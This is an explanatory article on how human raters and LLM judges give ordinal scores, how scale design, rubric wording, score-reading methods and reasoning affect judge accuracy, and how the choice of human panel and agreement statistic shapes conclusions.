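# Human and LLM-judge scores on ordinal scales: differences, biases and statistical correction

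## Ordinal scores from people and from language models

An ordinal score is a grade from a set of ordered categories whose spacing is unknown. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 4 is better than a 3, but nobody can say by how much. Teachers, examiners and survey respondents have given such scores for generations. Since about 2023, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have given them too. A model prompted to grade or compare pieces of text is called an LLM judge, or judge. Judges' scores increasingly replace human ones, especially in tests of other AI systems. The word "rater" covers both people and judges.

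Human experts and LLM judges can give very different scores to the same piece of work. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 answers from real high-school mathematics exams and had experts and four LLM judges mark them against a rubric, the written description of what earns which score. One question asked students to simplify a trigonometric function and use it to find a period, give the intervals where the function rises and prove an inequality. One student wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x and carried the wrong function through the rest of the answer. The expert gave 2 marks out of 14 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 11, although both had seen the mistake. The expert treated it as invalidating the later parts. Gemini labelled it a "Major Error" in its written rationale but awarded full credit for the period and partial credit for later steps, on the ground that their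 logic still held.

Gaps of that size are rare. Gemini's score differed from the expert's by five or more marks on 2.2% of the answers, and by two or more on 28.7%. A second human marker, who regraded 50 of the answers blind, matched the expert's score exactly 82% of the time and never differed from it by two marks or more. None of the four LLM judges (Gemini, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) matched it exactly on more than 38% of the answers.

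The differences look smaller on a 1-to-5 scale. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and an LLM judge applied the same rubrics to the same submissions. The judge's average score was 0.33 points above the human average for submissions linked to OpenAI's GPT models and 0.15 points above it for those linked to Claude.

### What the numbers stand for

An ordinal scale puts its points in order but doesn't specify how far apart they are. On an interval scale the steps are equal, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) gives the example of a survey question about software, with answers from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). Replacing those numbers with the letters A to E, or with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, loses no information. But the new numbers change the average, and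 may change any conclusion based on it.

Anyone who averages a judge's ordinal scores chooses how far apart to space the categories. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a judge sort each response into one of four categories (strong match, partial match, weak or ambiguous, no match) and averages them as 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Suppose model A gets six strong matches and four "no match" verdicts in ten responses, while model B gets ten partial matches. With the published values, A leads by 0.6 to 0.5. With evenly spaced values of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, B leads by 0.67 to 0.6, even though the judge's verdicts are the same.

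Syiem and Velloso explain that assuming even spacing can lead researchers to find effects that do not exist, miss real ones, and even put group averages in the wrong order. Statisticians largely agree that this problem affects single items, which most judge scores are, but still disagree about whether it affects sums of many survey items. Yet in a sample of 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference, the main venue for research on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 84 uses of the t-test, which assumes even spacing, on ordinal data and only ten uses of the regression models designed for such data.

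A rubric defines what each category means, but not how far apart the categories are. The seven-point rubric in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) describes every score in words. A response with "a small factual slip" can still get a 5, while one with "a clear factual or logical error" gets a 4. The rater still has to decide whether a given error is small or clear.

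Even experts using the same rubric can give very different scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar-exam question that reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the code that supplies a good-faith exception. Three human examiners applied the same rubric and gave it 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 treated the missing citation as decisive and placed the reasoning in the "unusable" tier. The other two gave credit for the substance of the argument. Three LLM judges (a Claude model, a Gemini model and GPT-5.4 Pro) gave scores in between, rating the reasoning as acceptable but not good.

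Most statistical treatments of ordinal scores assume that each text has a latent quality, a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. A rater divides this scale into categories at cutpoints, where one score changes to the next. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a regression model based on this assumption, the ordered logit, to put people and LLM judges on a common scale. In this model, two raters can see the same quality and still give a 3 and a 4, because their cutpoints differ. Latent quality remains an assumption, though. The Thai examiners may have disagreed about what makes a legal answer good, in which case no shift of cutpoints would reconcile their scores.

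All the scores so far come from absolute scoring, in which the rater grades one output at a time on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, the rater chooses the better of two outputs, sometimes with a tie allowed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which is standard for such choices, the probability that output A beats output B depends on the difference between their latent qualities.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pairwise comparison can put A above B but can't record that both are bad. An absolute scale can place both near the bottom. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 15 for six systems to 435 for thirty. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) warns that absolute scoring may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that its scores are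 likely to change more than pairwise verdicts do when the judge model changes.

### How a judge produces a score

To use a language model as a judge, a program fills in a template with the question, the text to grade, the rubric and an instruction about the reply format, then sends it to the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a typical template. It has instructions to act as an expert evaluator, a list of quality criteria for the task and a request for one overall rating from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The reply must be a single whole number in a fixed data format, with no other text.

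The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Where the score belongs, nearly all the probability should fall on the digits of the scale. For a decent but flawed answer, a judge might assign 2% to the digit 1, 5% to 2, 18% to 3, 55% to 4 and 20% to 5. The software then draws one digit with those probabilities. The user sees only that digit, probably a 4, and not how likely the others were. If the prompt asks for reasons before the score, the model first generates them token by token in the same way, and the probabilities for the digits depend on those reasons.

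A setting called temperature governs the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, while higher values increase the chance of picking others. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve open-weight judges score responses to 5,000 prompts, with each judge scoring every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges, including Qwen2.5 70B, gave their own most frequent score 70 to 80% of the time. The least consistent did so only 40 to 50% of the time. On a five-point scale, where most scores fall into two or three categories, this much variation can change which of two similar texts scores higher.

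### The MT-Bench result and its spread

The idea that an LLM judge could replace human raters owes much to Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects, and collected answers from six chatbots. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with human voters was also 85% when it scored each answer separately and the researchers turned those scores into comparisons.

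Those percentages leave out ties. When ties were included, and GPT-4's verdict was counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4's agreement with people dropped to 66% and people's agreement with each other to 63%. Random choice would give 33%. The comparison also contained many easy cases, since the six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when they differed greatly in quality. The result supports only the claim that in 2023 a strong LLM judge could pick the better of two chatbot answers about as reliably as one graduate student could predict another's choice.

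Newer judges have barely changed this figure. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, from GPT-4o to early 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agreement was 79 to 85% with ties excluded, but much lower after correction for chance. The judges did improve on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. GPT-4o reached 67% there and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96%. Agreement on MT-Bench has probably stalled because its labels record preferences, on which people differ, so even a much better judge has little room to improve.

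Results also vary by task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models on 20 sets of human annotations. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's graded scores and the human ones (1 would mean identical order) was 0.82 for steps in solving school mathematics problems and 0.17 for a set of Chinese-to-English translations.

A more recent comparison favours human raters over LLM judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on three grading tasks from software engineering, with scales of 1 to 5 or 0 to 4. It compared how closely each judge matched the pooled human score with how closely a single human rater matched the rest of the panel. The human rater came closer in all nine comparisons.

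Public chatbot rankings such as AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard rely on LLM judges. Safety tests also use them to label bad behaviour. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable dynamics in AI, the judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of yes-or-no labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%. Judges also supply rewards for training, where a model learns to produce outputs that score well. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-20B as its judge and found that it matched human annotation on 89.3% of rubric items. The disagreements matter more in training than in a ranking, because training can push a model towards outputs that the judge overrates.

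Gemini scored the trigonometry answer too generously, but the three LLM judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were stricter than human experts about whether a text satisfied a rubric item.

### What people and judges each offer

The plainest difference between human and LLM judges is cost. For *Beyond One Path* (2026), two graduate-level annotators scored 296 records at 10 dollars an hour. They first received written guidelines and worked examples, and attended a session to align their reading of the rubric. At an assumed but not unusual two minutes a record, one such annotator would need 33 hours to score a thousand records and would cost about 330 dollars. The LLM judges that Norman and colleagues tested cost between 15 cents and 5 dollars per million input tokens in April 2026. Scoring a thousand records of a thousand tokens each would therefore cost at most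 5 dollars, plus the cost of the output if the judge writes out its reasons. The gap in speed is even larger, since Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in five weeks.

LLM judges also seem more repeatable than people, since at temperature zero they nearly always return the same score for the same text, but repeatable scores can still agree poorly with human ones. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, older judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 responses three times on a scale of 0 to 100. They gave the identical score all three times for 97% and 92% of the responses, respectively, but their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34. The nine human raters correlated with one another at 0.97 on average. LLaMA's scores also ran 23 points too high. Over longer periods, even the judges' repeatability is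 in doubt because a company may retrain or retire a closed model at any time, as Bavaresco and colleagues note.

Human scores carry authority. Readers' scores directly measure whether readers find a summary clear, while a language model judge's scores are a prediction of them. When the question is whether an exam answer deserves to pass, an examiner can be held accountable for the decision. But people don't always agree. When six people rated how well 400 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to changes in code) captured the change, on a scale of 0 to 4, He and colleagues found that all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages.

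Anyone who relies on a judge's scores therefore has to decide which people's ratings to use as the standard and what to do when those ratings conflict. They then need to know whether the judge scores above or below that standard, whether it does so on every text or only on some, and whether a statistical model can capture the difference. If a judge is lenient by a constant amount, its scores are shifted along the latent scale, and a model can estimate and remove the shift. If it scores algebra slips leniently in some answers and harshly in others, with no pattern that a model could detect, only more human grading will help.

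## Setting up the judge: scale, rubric and how the score is read

A judge can give the same text different scores depending on how its prompt asks for them. Whoever sets up a judge has to choose a scale, word the rubric, decide whether the model should reason before scoring, and turn its output into a number. Researchers have tested each choice, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025.

### The number of points on the scale

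*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) reports an experiment that changed only the scale. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B, with any reasoning mode switched off.

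For each item, the researchers separately averaged the twelve human scores and the six judges' scores, then computed the intraclass correlation between the two sets of averages. The intraclass correlation equals 1 only if the two sets are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if the judges score every item half a point higher than the humans do.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
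|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement between people and the LLM judges was highest on the 0-to-5 scale, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Its overall lead of 0.013 over the 0-to-100 scale is too small to mean much, because changing the temperature alone, from 0.7 to 1, raised Gemini's agreement with people on the 0-to-100 scale from 0.704 to 0.784. The evidence against the 0-to-10 scale, which came last on five of the six benchmarks, looks stronger, but much of the drop came from the six male raters. Their agreement with the judges fell from 0.839 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.751 on the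 0-to-10 scale, while the six women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805.

Raters could also give fractions, such as 3.7, on every scale, so the experiment compared ranges of numbers. It provides little evidence of how many separate categories a judge can tell apart.

Other evidence on that question is mixed. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a comparison of systems that answer questions about meetings, uses a judge that scores answers 0, 1 or 2. It bases this choice on ELITR-Bench, an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. When compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores fell into only three distinguishable groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10.

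A scale with more points can still help with ranking. Girrbach and colleagues took pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had preferred one, and had LLM judges score each response separately. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50% of pairs, the same in 43% and lower in 7%. On a 1-to-10 scale, the figures were 61%, 27% and 12%. The finer scale produced fewer ties, and agreement with GPT-4 rose by more than twice as many percentage points as disagreement.

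A coarse scale is easier to define in words and suits scores that people will read one at a time, while a finer one suits ranking. If human scores already exist, the judge should use the same scale, because scores don't convert cleanly from one scale to another. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared each judge's scores on three scales after converting them to a common range. The intraclass correlation between a judge's scores averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chatbot answers.

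### Labels, reference answers and rubric text

Small changes in wording also move scores. While using a judge to test a financial advice assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*) noticed that adding one example of a 4-point response to the prompt shifted the scores of other, unrelated responses.

They then ran five judges at temperature zero on four sets of responses and changed one part of the prompt at a time. In one test they replaced the labels 1 to 5 with the letters E to A, or with Roman numerals. GPT-4o changed 18 to 20% of its scores under letters and 16 to 23% under Roman numerals, usually by one point. The open model Qwen3-32B was less steady, and Roman numerals changed 52% of its scores on MT-Bench answers. (Listing the rubric's levels in a different order also changed scores, which is a form of position bias.)

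These changes had little effect on accuracy. On BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses scored by people, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.567 with digits, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. The new labels probably changed the scores mostly of texts that were already close to a cutpoint. Roman numerals mostly helped GPT-4o but mostly hurt DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 judges, although Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional labels. It is safer to choose one set of labels and keep it, since scores collected under different labels aren't comparable.

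Reference answers had a larger effect. When the prompt included a reference answer marked 5, between 35% and 49% of scores changed, depending on the judge and dataset, and this time accuracy improved. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.55 to 0.63 on a second dataset, FLASK, although the higher figures also involved a majority vote over three runs. Reference answers marked 1 to 4 were riskier, because DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 judges tended to give other responses the same score as the reference. A prompt with a single reference answer should therefore use one that deserves full marks.

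Including the full rubric in the prompt can raise or lower an LLM judge's agreement with people. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared prompts that contained the full rubric with prompts that gave only the scale and, for essays scored on several traits, the trait names. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large gaps more than small ones. For one overall score per essay, the full rubric raised the agreement of Llama 3.1 70B with people from 0.53 to 0.60. For essays scored on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary, it lowered the model's agreement from 0.32 to 0.24, though two of the five models did slightly better with the full rubric on those essays. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long definitions of several traits interfere with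 one another.

If so, the remedy is to ask about one criterion at a time. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare successful and failed attempts by AI agents at programming tasks. With any one of three criteria (meeting the requirements, correct output format, no signs of errors), the model scored the successful attempt higher in 75 to 76% of pairs. Averaging the scores on all three raised this to 78%, though part of that gain may come from averaging more scores.

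### Three ways to read a score

Suppose a judge grades text A on a scale of 1 to 5 and assigns the five digits probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20. Software can draw one digit at random with those probabilities, in which case it returns a 4 only 45% of the time. It can take the most probable digit, which is 4. Or it can compute the probability-weighted mean:

1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.65

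The choice matters most when the judge scores a second text of similar quality:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.65 |
| Text B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.06 |

The two texts tie on their most probable scores, but B's mean score is 0.41 higher. If one digit is drawn for each text, B scores higher 46% of the time, A scores higher 24% of the time, and they tie 30% of the time.

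*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested these readings on pairs of responses with a known better one, using GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. The mean was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, without first writing an explanation, the most probable score was right for 84% of pairs (counting each tie as half right) and the mean for 88%. Ties explain nearly all of that gap. The most probable score tied 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the better response in 72% of those. On a 99-point scale, the most probable score still tied 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to 82%.

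The mean has a theoretical flaw, because it treats the steps between scores as equal. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that uses only the order of the scores. It subtracts the chance that A's score would be higher from the chance that B's would be, which gives 0.46 − 0.24 = 0.22 for the texts above. With GPT-4o, this method was right for 87.8% of pairs, against 88.0% for the mean. Assuming equal steps therefore seems to do little harm when deciding which of two texts is better.

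Kwok and colleagues found the same advantage with a newer judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash's single scores tied 26.7% of pairs, and its means tied none. Reading the mean from one call was about as accurate as averaging single scores from sixteen calls. But fewer ties can mean more errors. In one case, the judge scored a good and a bad attempt at speeding up a slow database query, a hundred times each on a 1-to-5 scale. With single scores, the good attempt won 12 times, the two tied 88 times, and the bad attempt never won. With means, the good attempt won 69 times and the bad one 31 times. Tossing a coin for each single-score tie would have given about 56 correct verdicts, so the mean added information. Someone who considers a wrong verdict worse than a tie might still prefer the single scores.

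The mean also helps less with absolute scores than with rankings. Girrbach and colleagues compared both readings with reference scores from people and from GPT-4 on several datasets. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average correlation with the reference scores was 0.61 for ordinary ten-point scores and 0.60 for means. For Qwen3 14B, it was 0.53 for ordinary scores and only 0.29 for means. Prometheus, a small model trained as a judge, didn't follow the prompt and gave no usable probabilities. The mean therefore needs to be checked on a sample that people have also scored.

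Probability-weighted scores can't be computed directly for models that don't provide token probabilities. *RubricRefine* (2026), which used these scores to choose between an agent's candidate answers, had to leave out OpenAI's o3-mini for this reason. Kwok and colleagues note that some of the strongest models don't provide them either. With such a judge, the user can only estimate the score distribution by calling the model repeatedly.

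### Reasoning before the score

Asking for an explanation before the score narrows the score distribution. Once a judge has written that a response contains a serious error, a low score may be almost certain. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a brief explanation cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. The score is still uncertain, since another run might produce a different explanation and a different score, but the probabilities from a single run no longer reflect that uncertainty.

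This can make the mean less useful. When judges gave scores and the researchers read the mean, leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. Explaining lowered accuracy from 79% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B when it scored responses one at a time, but only from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o.

None of those judges was trained in extended reasoning, as newer models are, and results for models with that training are more favourable. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models judged more accurately and resisted several biases better with their reasoning mode on. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in three small Qwen3 judges that chose the better of two responses. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge can check the steps. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes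 made verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

The gains from reasoning also depend on the model. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, had LLM judges mark 900 conversations in which students explained their answers to mathematics questions. Each judge gave a pass or fail on every criterion. Frohn measured how well these marks agreed with the majority verdict of three trained people, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.70 without reasoning to 0.76 at low effort, then levelled off. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 0.71 at minimal effort to 0.78 at medium. GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.76 without reasoning to 0.71 at low effort, and returned to 0.76 only at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate, stayed at about 0.79 at every setting. High effort nearly doubled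 the cost of GPT-5.4, from $3.22 to $6.12 per thousand calls.

It is less clear whether these results carry over to ordinal scores for writing. Frohn cites a 2025 experiment by Yoshida in which the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini scored English learners' essays less accurately than GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason. Reasoning is a good default when the judge has something to verify, such as a proof or a program, but it needs to be tested against human scores when the judge is rating impressions of quality. The mean can still be used when the judge reasons first. Kwok and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to analyse each attempt before scoring it, and the mean was still more accurate than the single score.

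### Repeated calls

A single sampled score is a noisy measurement. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated the scoring, even the most consistent judges deviated from their own most frequent score in at least one in five ratings. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, Qwen2.5 70B gave even the responses that GPT-4 had rejected an average between 7 and 8. The preferred responses scored only slightly higher, so a small amount of noise can hide the difference.

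Newer judges may be more consistent than older ones. In Frohn's experiment, each model's pass-or-fail verdicts agreed across repeated calls with a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97 for the GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3 Flash at a temperature of 1. The comparison with older judges favours them, though, because a pass-or-fail verdict has less room to vary than a score on a ten-point scale. Taking a majority vote over three, five or seven calls did not significantly improve accuracy. Averaging reduces variation between calls but does not correct an error that every call shares.

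Repetition is more useful when scores are ordinal and close together. Kwok and colleagues reduced ties from 26.7% of pairs with single scores to 5.5% by averaging sixteen calls. But a small difference can take many calls to detect. If a judge draws scores for texts A and B from the distributions above, the difference between their averages after ten calls each has a standard error of about 0.45, larger than the true difference of 0.41. After a hundred calls each, the standard error falls to 0.14. Reading the score probabilities directly gives the exact means from one call per text, as long as the judge scores without reasoning first.

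Setting the temperature to 0 makes scores repeatable, but it may not improve their agreement with people. In Frohn's experiment, GPT-5.4 Nano's agreement with people was 0.56 at temperature 0 and 0.75 at temperature 1. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, agreement was almost the same at both temperatures. The GPT-5.4 models accept a temperature setting only when their reasoning is off.

### Absolute scoring or pairwise comparison

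In absolute scoring, two texts in the same category tie even if one is better. A pairwise comparison without a tie option forces the judge to pick a winner even when the texts are equal. Allowing ties fixes this but lets the judge avoid close calls. When Wang and colleagues added a tie option for Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy fell from 74% to 73%, and with five grades of preference it fell to 70%. Their pairs all had a clear winner, so a tie could never be fully right, but the option would have helped on pairs of equal quality.

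Which method is more accurate depends on the judge. Without explanations, GPT-4o picked the better response in 90.5% of pairs when it saw both, against 88.0% when it scored each separately and the researchers compared the means. Llama 3.1 8B did better when scoring separately, at 79% against 69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a strong judge can make good use of the second response.

Absolute scoring and pairwise comparison can also contradict each other. A judge may score text A above text B and then prefer B when it sees them together. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) attributes such conflicts mainly to absolute scoring, where the judge has to rely on a poorly calibrated internal scale. In a pairwise comparison, the judge can measure each text against the other.

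A compromise is to show the judge both texts and ask it to score each one, which still records whether both are bad. With GPT-4o, this was 87.6% accurate, no better than scoring the texts separately, but with Llama 3.1 8B it reached 77%, well above the 69% for simply choosing between them.

Finding only the best text requires fewer pairwise comparisons. Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with two others, then compare every candidate with the few that did best. With thirty candidates and five front-runners, that takes 165 comparisons instead of 435. This method doesn't reliably rank the weaker candidates, and it can't show whether the winner is good enough to use. Deciding whether a text is good enough requires a score on a fixed scale, as does comparing results directly with grades that people have already given.

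## Choosing the human ratings and measuring agreement with them

An LLM judge's agreement with human raters depends on who the raters are and which statistic is used to measure it. Changing either one can make the same judge scores look good or worthless.

### One judge, two human panels

SummEval, a standard dataset for testing LLM judges, contains 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The 2021 SummEval paper reports that the experts' average ratings hardly correlated with the crowdworkers', and it uses only the experts' ratings in its analysis.

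Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, measured how this split affects the apparent quality of an LLM judge. The open model Qwen2.5 32B scored every summary once on each dimension, and Narayanan correlated those scores separately with each panel's average.

| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
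| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

A better judge would not have closed the gap. Across six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Other models agree with the experts to a similar degree. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.75 with SummEval's human ratings, almost certainly the experts', for seven judges including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama 4 models.

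Each crowdworker agreed well with the other four, so they were not answering at random. Researchers usually check a panel by its reliability, the expected correlation between its average ratings and those of a second panel of the same kind. For coherence, reliability was 0.79 for the three experts and 0.83 for the five crowdworkers. Researchers often correct for rater noise by dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability. Here that raises the judge's coherence correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03. Both panels pass the reliability check, which does not detect that they were rating different things.

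### What reliability misses

Narayanan found the difference by examining the sources of variation in each panel's ratings. For each dimension, one can calculate the share of variance due to the system that wrote the summary by averaging the ratings of each system's 100 summaries, then dividing the variance of those 16 averages by the variance of all 1,600 ratings. If the systems were equally good, this share would still be about 0.9%, because averages of 100 ratings differ a little by chance.

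The system that wrote the summary explained 18 to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, depending on the dimension, but only 0.6 to 1.2% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than expected by chance. The source article explained 11 to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers consistently rated the summaries of some articles above those of others, but did not distinguish between the systems. Since SummEval is meant for comparing systems, their ratings are of little use there, even if they are reliable. They might be useful for finding out which articles produce summaries that readers like.

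This check can reject a panel but cannot prove that a panel is right. A rater who only counted words would pass it, because the system that wrote a summary explains 34% of the variance in log length. The system explained 32 to 45% of the variance in the judge's scores, more than in the experts', and this share fell only slightly when Narayanan removed the effect of length.

Nobody knows why the panels diverged. SummEval suggested that the crowdworkers let one overall impression drive all four ratings. If so, their ratings should have tracked the experts' overall opinion, but that correlation was only 0.07. The procedures also differed, in that the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. The crowdworkers were screened native English speakers earning an average of 12 dollars an hour, so the result is poor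 evidence that crowdworkers are careless. It also comes from one dataset and one family of judges. Narayanan examined 13 datasets and found no other that allowed the same check on individual texts.

On the datasets with graded scores, Bavaresco and colleagues (2024) found that all eleven of their LLM judges correlated better with non-experts than with experts, so closer agreement with experts is not a general rule. However, their experts and non-experts mostly rated different texts for different tasks, and the experts may just have had harder material. The SummEval comparison is cleaner because both panels rated the same summaries, but it is much narrower.

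High agreement among LLM judges, like high agreement among crowdworkers, doesn't show that their ratings are the right ones to use. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested five judges on SummEval and two other datasets, and found that clarifying the rubrics without reference to human labels made the judges agree more with each other but no more with people. The right panel of human raters depends on what the scores are for. If a judge will stand in for examiners, examiners should supply the ratings. If it will predict what customers find helpful, customers should supply them, even if a panel of linguists would agree with each other more.

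### When more than one score is defensible

Even a well-chosen panel may face texts with no single correct score. The three Thai examiners who gave the same answer 1, 7 and 8 using the same rubric had each read it reasonably. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may also consider several scores correct. Most rating forms still require one score, and people and LLM judges may choose differently among scores that both consider acceptable.

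Suppose a team wants a judge to label 100 comments as toxic or not. Forty are clearly toxic, forty are clearly harmless and twenty could reasonably go either way. When people must pick one label, they call all twenty "not toxic". Judge A also rates both labels as reasonable for the twenty, but picks "toxic" when it must choose. Judge B rates only "not toxic" as reasonable for them. On single labels, A agrees with people on 80 comments and B on all 100. But if the team wants to remove everything that someone could reasonably call toxic, A is the better choice, because it would remove the same 60 comments as people would, while B would remove only 40.

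Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people and LLM judges for every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. They prove that single answers can't reveal the response sets unless the instructions tell raters how to resolve doubtful cases. For example, if 70% of raters choose "not toxic", the percentage would be the same whether all of them reject the other label or half of them would have accepted it too.

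Their experiments covered eleven tasks, including fluency, relevance and toxicity, and eight commercial models from 2023 and 2024. Each judge answered every item ten times in both formats. The judges differed widely in how they chose a single answer when both seemed acceptable. When a judge picked the negative answer on the fluency of SummEval summaries, it would also have accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. On toxicity, Mistral Small ranked first of the eight judges by response sets but seventh by single answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by single answers, but its decisions to allow or remove comments matched people's decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small's did. In the final version of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues, which adds a ninth model, the largest loss from choosing a judge by single answers is 31%.

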